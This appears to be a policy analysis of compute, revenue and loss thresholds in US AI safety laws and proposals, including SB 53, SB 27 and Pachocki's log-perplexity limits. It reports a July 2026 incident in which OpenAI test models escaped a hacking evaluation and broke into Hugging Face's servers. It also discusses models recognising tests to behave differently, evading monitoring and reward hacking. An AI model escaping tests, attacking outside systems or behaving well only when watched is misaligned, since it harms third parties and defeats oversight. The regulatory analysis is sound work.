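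Two versions of California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have moved the compute threshold in opposite directions over time. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that a developer could expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model had in 2024. As training methods improved, developers would have needed less compute to reach that level, so the threshold would have fallen automatically.

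The final version dropped that second test and added a cost condition. A model had to use more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, so the effective threshold was the larger of two numbers:

threshold = 10^26 or $100 million ÷ price per FLOP

Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million. If the price of computation halves, a model has to use more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered. This threshold would have risen as chips became cheaper, even if no one had found the exempt models harmless. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute number, but changing the $100 million would have required a new law.

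### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

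Stricter duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year:

| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Intended uses and restrictions | Also risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
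| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |

The law mainly requires disclosure. A large developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it has described, but the state doesn't set the tests.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP now excludes some of the models the law was meant to cover. Most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, would not count as frontier models because they stayed below the threshold even with reinforcement learning included. Anthropic could still count as a frontier developer, since one training run above the threshold is enough, but the law requires release reports only for models that exceed it.

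According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the Legislature requires the department to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that "frontier model" keeps applying to models at the frontier of AI development. The department must consider federal and international definitions. It must also prefer rules that are simple, that let developers know before training whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify.

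A compute threshold is simple and gives early notice, but it is harder to verify. Several leading developers own the chips they train on, so no cloud provider can check their compute figures.

The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature then has to pass. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Amendments made in response to the bill's opponents removed that power, dropped mandatory independent audits and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

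The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. The New York law gives developers less time than California's to report an incident, at 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

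A legislature can set a compute threshold in the statute or leave it to an agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that agencies can act faster and often have more expertise, but their rules are easier to challenge in court. An agency generally can't override a threshold set in a statute. A legislature can also combine the two approaches by passing a broad definition and letting an agency fill in and update the details, as the final version of SB 1047 would have done for compute.

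A federal law could suspend the state thresholds. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, though nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would block, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed it with a badly chosen threshold, the states could not correct the mistake during that period. At the recent pace, the frontier would rise about 42 ECI points over those three years.

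### How long a change takes

The record on the ECI has been broken about every seven weeks since late 2024. The European procedure takes three to six months after the Commission adopts a change, long enough for two to four new records at that pace. The Commission also needs time beforehand to prepare its proposal.

California's procedure is slower. For its first review, the Department of Technology accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, so nobody commenting could take account of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released later that month, or of Anthropic's December disclosure about compute. The department's recommendations are due by January 2027. If the Legislature acts on them as quickly as it did on SB 53, the governor will sign a new law in the autumn of 2027 and it will take effect in January 2028. That is 19 months after the comments closed. If training methods improve sixfold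 a year, the gain in efficiency over those 19 months would be:

6^(19/12) ≈ 17

If the department chose a threshold that was right for the methods of June 2026, developers could by January 2028 train a model just below it with 17 times the effective compute those earlier methods would have given. If efficiency only doubles each year, the factor is still three. California would need a safety margin of roughly that size at the start, and a further margin to last until the next change, unless the department looked at newer evidence than the public comments or the Legislature moved faster in an emergency.

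Both procedures are fast enough to raise a threshold as training runs grow. Almost two years passed between GPT-4 and Grok 3, and Grok 4 was still the largest known run a year after its release, so a yearly review could have kept up. Accounting for better methods is much harder, because no single release shows how far they have lowered the compute needed for a dangerous model.

### The campaign for 10^25

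In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules would apply only to companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic repeats these conditions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Covered companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and, within six months of the law's passage, start giving independent evaluators access to their models. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a dangerous model, and proposes several ways to limit that power.

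A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. Anthropic gives no schedule for raising the compute threshold.

On 30 November, David Sacks criticized a 10^25 threshold as far below the frontier and argued that it would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers. Large laboratories could absorb those costs more easily, EconoTimes reports, so rules meant for safety could protect established companies from competition.

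That is a good argument against a threshold of 10^25 with no other condition, since many startups could afford the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimated a run of that size would cost. But under Anthropic's proposal, a startup that trained such a model would have no duties until it had $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. Few small companies or independent developers would come near either figure.

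The size tests also explain why experts in Europe could recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 while Anthropic recommends the reverse for the United States. Europe's threshold applies to companies of any size, so raising it is one way to exempt small developers. Anthropic would exempt them based on their size, so it can set the compute threshold low enough to cover efficient models from large companies, including most of Anthropic's own models.

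Tests based on company size exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model efficiently or by distillation, however low the compute threshold is. California's revenue test can also exempt a well-funded company that has not yet begun to sell anything, and because it uses the previous year's revenue, it can take effect late for a company that is growing fast. A spending test covers both kinds of company, but a fixed dollar amount goes out of date, as a fixed compute threshold does. Anthropic spent so little on compute in 2023 that a $1 billion test of research spending would probably have exempted it that year.

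### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness in California's law. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack when the models got out of the test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realized that its test was responsible. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two models, one of them unreleased, between 9 and 13 July, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

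It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report this under SB 53, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The doubt comes from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

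The compute threshold could also matter, because developers have to report only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the two models. But a lower threshold alone would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Even if both models were frontier models, the break-in caused no deaths and may not have met any of the definitions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its models during testing (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

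Governor Newsom of California published the results of a state review of AI safety on 18 November. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommends state safety standards, independent testing during training and after release, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. It also recommends letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It does not recommend a new compute threshold.

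### AB 1 and SB 27

California legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026 that would use 10^25 FLOP. The first, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that it lowers the threshold to 10^25. The second is State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit how fast the largest companies can use AI to improve AI. Both bills combine the lower threshold with a test of the developer's size:

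| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Size test | What the size test decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Who has the stricter duties |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research above $1 billion | Who is covered at all |
| AB 1 | 10^25 | Frontier AI research above $100 million | Who has the strictest duties |
| SB 27 | 10^25 | Frontier AI research above $1 billion | Whose research the state limits |

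AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. Large developers would also have to let state-assigned evaluators work inside the company. The bill widens the definition of a critical safety incident to include escapes like the one in July, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 24 hours. Sacks's objection is stronger against AB 1 than against Anthropic's proposal, because some of the bill's requirements apply to every frontier developer. A startup that spent $10 million training one model could have duties under the bill, though not the heaviest ones.

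SB 27 would impose two main limits from 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of a company's compute that it can use for frontier AI research and development. The other would require a company to wait for a period after last changing a model before using it to automate such research. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting period blank for now. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety work.

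Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. That is much faster than any existing procedure for changing a compute threshold, but the adjustments would apply to the caps on a company's research, not to the 10^25 figure, which is part of the bill's definitions. The start date looks optimistic, since the legislative session begins in earnest only on 4 January and SB 53 became law only in late September of the year it passed.

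Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) they say they think its compute threshold could undermine it. Models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt from both of the bill's limits, so a company could use them for its AI research. They argue that methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model just below the threshold to outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after a waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

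How soon that happens depends on how large the older models are and how fast efficiency grows. If the older model used 10^26 FLOP, a new one trained with just under 10^25 needs methods ten times as efficient to match it. That takes about 15 months if efficiency grows sixfold each year, and about seven months if it grows sixtyfold. If the older model used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as some of the 2026 Claude models may have, the times fall to about seven months and three months. So a company whose best models are very large may not be able to use the loophole yet, but one that trains as efficiently as Anthropic says it does could already use it.

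## Limits based on prediction loss or capability instead of compute

Training compute does not reflect better methods, which creates the loophole in SB 27. Pretraining loss reflects many of them, because a developer that pretrains more efficiently gets a lower loss from the same compute. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that frontier developers use log-perplexity, together with other measures, to set shared limits on how far they develop their models.

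### Pachocki's proposal

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and on a concrete advance in understanding or monitoring AI that they must make before anyone goes past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then agree on the next limit and its condition. Sam Altman backed the idea at once. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

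Pachocki predicts further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them today. This is the best argument for a general measure, because a test for hacking won't detect a danger that nobody has thought of.

The proposal resembles Hashim's threshold in moving up one step at a time, but most of the details differ:

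| | Hashim's threshold | Pachocki's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Training compute | Log-perplexity and other measures |
| At the line | Developers test the model | Developers stop |
| Condition for moving it | Tests find nothing dangerous | Developers make a stated advance in oversight |
| Who applies it | A regulator | The developers |

Pachocki's limit would stay fixed until developers can oversee their models better, and passing tests would not be enough to change it. The limit also does not depend on capability waves, because each developer measures its own model and nobody has to infer one company's capabilities from another's compute. If the limit held, it might even produce a wave, because the leading developers would stop and the others would catch up.

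Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit doesn't require an estimate of how fast pretraining methods are improving. If a company learns to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the same limit still applies to it. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that perplexity is directionally much better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

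### OpenAI's loss curve

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate log-perplexity. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%, then:

log-perplexity = (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 3 ≈ 0.84

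Perplexity itself is e raised to that number, here about 2.3.

OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are averages per token, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of 40% (e^−0.91), and the mathematics model 47%. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 corresponds to about 50%. Small changes in this number have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, it is also hard to justify any particular limit.

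In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss by fitting two straight lines to these data, with a break in February 2026 and without an unreleased model. How soon a limit would matter depends on which rate continues. Starting from 0.76:

| Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, the rate since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |
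| 0.06, the average since GPT-3.5 | 12 months | 16 months |
| 0.022, the earlier rate | 33 months | 44 months |

OpenAI's unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have covered some of that distance already.

The middle row matters because the recent rate may reflect a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's break. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied what it had learned in the meantime, and then used chips it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be sure of this, but considers it the leading explanation and criticizes METR for leaving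 it out. A backlog seems at least as likely as a lasting sevenfold speed-up, because METR has only a few months of data after the break.

METR has also tried to explain why capability indexes show no matching break. In a research note of 5 December, covered in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), it suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Log-perplexity measures the prediction of one token at a time, while a model solving a hard problem may write thousands. A model could therefore become much better at predicting single tokens without improving as much at solving hard problems. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

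The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the test. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, and recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they may have improved more on this test than at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ivanov calculated the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mix of other material, and found that losses on the three were strongly correlated. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it, because the 19 didn't include any of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI could settle it by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose.

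### Comparing loss between developers

Loss per token is unsuitable for a limit shared by several companies because developers split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses not comparable. A model that splits the same text into more, shorter tokens usually has a lower loss per token, because each token is easier to predict.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,200 characters. Company A's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, produces 300 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token. Company B's tokenizer produces 400 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.72. The loss for the whole text is the loss per token times the number of tokens, and dividing by the number of characters gives a figure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

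A: 0.90 × 300 / 1,200 = 0.225 per character

B: 0.72 × 400 / 1,200 = 0.240 per character

Per token, B's model looks 20% better. Per character, it is about 7% worse.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) warns that Anthropic's models would appear much closer to any limit on loss per token, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference is easy, which is correct because the arithmetic is simple.

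OpenAI's curve may also lack this conversion, since Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. If that tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be 0.904 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The improvement from GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.006, more than two years' worth at METR's earlier rate. Such an error in 2024 could not have created a break in 2026, but it would make the earlier period look flatter than it was and the later acceleration look larger.

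Differences in test data are harder to remove. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) notes that loss depends on the text as well as the tokenizer, since some text is more predictable. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan considers only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves comparable. Even comparing slopes requires care, because a tokenizer that reduces every loss by a third also reduces the slope by a third.

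A fair comparison would need a test text that no developer had trained on. Ivanov did this for open-weight models by collecting text written after all of them had been trained, then correcting for differences between their tokenizers. For closed models, an outside evaluator would have to keep the text secret, replace it regularly and get access to the version of each company's model that existed before reinforcement learning. That is feasible but much more intrusive than asking a cloud provider how many chips a company rented.

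### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December, presenting Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can be a lot. If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go below a loss of 0.85, the limit would have looked strict, because GPT-4 was at about 0.91. Yet Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.5, released three years later, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which was at 0.876. OpenAI could have released every model up to GPT-5.5 without reaching the limit, while its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by more than 30 points. Pachocki's proposal does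 allow for "other measurements", and this example suggests that in some years it would have to rely mostly on them.

Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the measured loss by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. Researchers have found loss reliable partly because developers want it to be low. Under a limit, they would want it to look high, which is easy to arrange. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable the model is.

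Overconfidence is a subtler way to do it. Suppose a model chooses between two possible tokens and its favorite is correct 80% of the time. If it gives its favorite a probability of 80%, its average loss is:

0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 ≈ 0.50

If the developer adjusts the model to give the same favorite a probability of 99%, the loss is:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61 ≈ 0.93

The loss has nearly doubled even though the guesses are identical. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes this trade-off between confidence and accuracy and finds that the model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. An evaluator with access to the model could detect this trick and reverse it by rescaling the probabilities. Davidmanheim thinks a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, except by a developer who deliberately sabotages it.

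Kaplan's remaining objection is that if developers can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A model can learn to earn its rewards in ways the developer never intended.

If Ivanov's finding for open-weight models also holds for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75% of the current rate. This is an upper limit because, with pretraining capped, developers would presumably improve reinforcement learning faster than they did in the data. Halving the pace would still be a large effect, and Ivanov points out that it might even be the right amount of slowing.

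The slowdown might not last after the limit moved. Lorica points out that developers could spend the wait finding better training methods, as does Zach Stein-Perlman in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. If methods became six times as efficient during a year of waiting, each developer could get six times the effective compute from the same chips in its next run. Stein-Perlman adds that a rival outside the agreement could steal those methods. He would rather cap companies' compute use or delay the deployment of new models, and he wants any limit to cover AI research as well as training runs. SB 27's limits are roughly of this kind.

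Kaplan proposes using several measures instead of loss alone. By oaoage's account, they cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The monitoring measure is close to what Pachocki wants, but Pachocki would make better monitoring a condition for going past a limit, while Kaplan would count the failure of monitoring as part of the measurement.

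Days before Kaplan's article, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative metric. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had made a start. It reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. These figures are more closely related to the danger Kaplan worries about than loss is, but they depend on records that only the company has. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them about the same access as its own risk teams. However, Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment that autumn left readers able to see the main conclusions about risk but unable to check most of the evidence. Rival companies asked to stop at a limit would have to trust the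 evaluators.

### Capability tests as the trigger

A limit could instead depend directly on what models can do. O'Shei argues that developers should test whether a model completes tasks, respects limits on its access and behaves safely in isolated environments, because perplexity can't predict what an agent will do with a password to a real system. Such tests capture gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning. A regulator using them doesn't need to know how much compute a developer used or how efficiently.

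But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. By then the developer has spent the money and has a reason to use the model, and someone could steal it. Testing can itself be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, which helps with skills that improve gradually but helps less when reinforcement learning adds a lot of capability late. Developers could use a forecast from pretraining loss to decide when to start testing more often, even if loss is a poor basis for a limit.

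Tests also become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach 100%. ARC-AGI clearly separated models at an ECI of 140 from those at 150, but by Epoch's formula a model at 166, GPT-6 Astra's level, should score 98.7%, and one at 176 should score 99.8%. Nine months of progress at the recent pace would therefore add only about one percentage point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities needed for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

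A test that wears out is less of a problem for a single limit than for a series of them. If a regulator wants to know whether a model can break into a typical company's network, the test is still useful after every new model passes it. To set the next limit, the regulator needs a harder test, and evaluators have to build it before models reach that level. With a general index such as the ECI, the regulator doesn't have to choose one skill, but the scores are too uncertain for a sharp line. If the limit were 170, a model measured at 168 could easily be over it. An unchanged model could also cross the limit months after its release because Epoch had refitted the index.

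Low scores will also become less convincing. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests. If they do, a model could behave well in a test and differently elsewhere. Developers would also have a reason to keep scores low if a high score meant they had to stop. They could give a model fewer tokens for reasoning or leave out tools that customers will have. Evaluators would need to set those conditions themselves and try hard to get the best performance out of each model, which makes each test more expensive and limits how many models they can examine.
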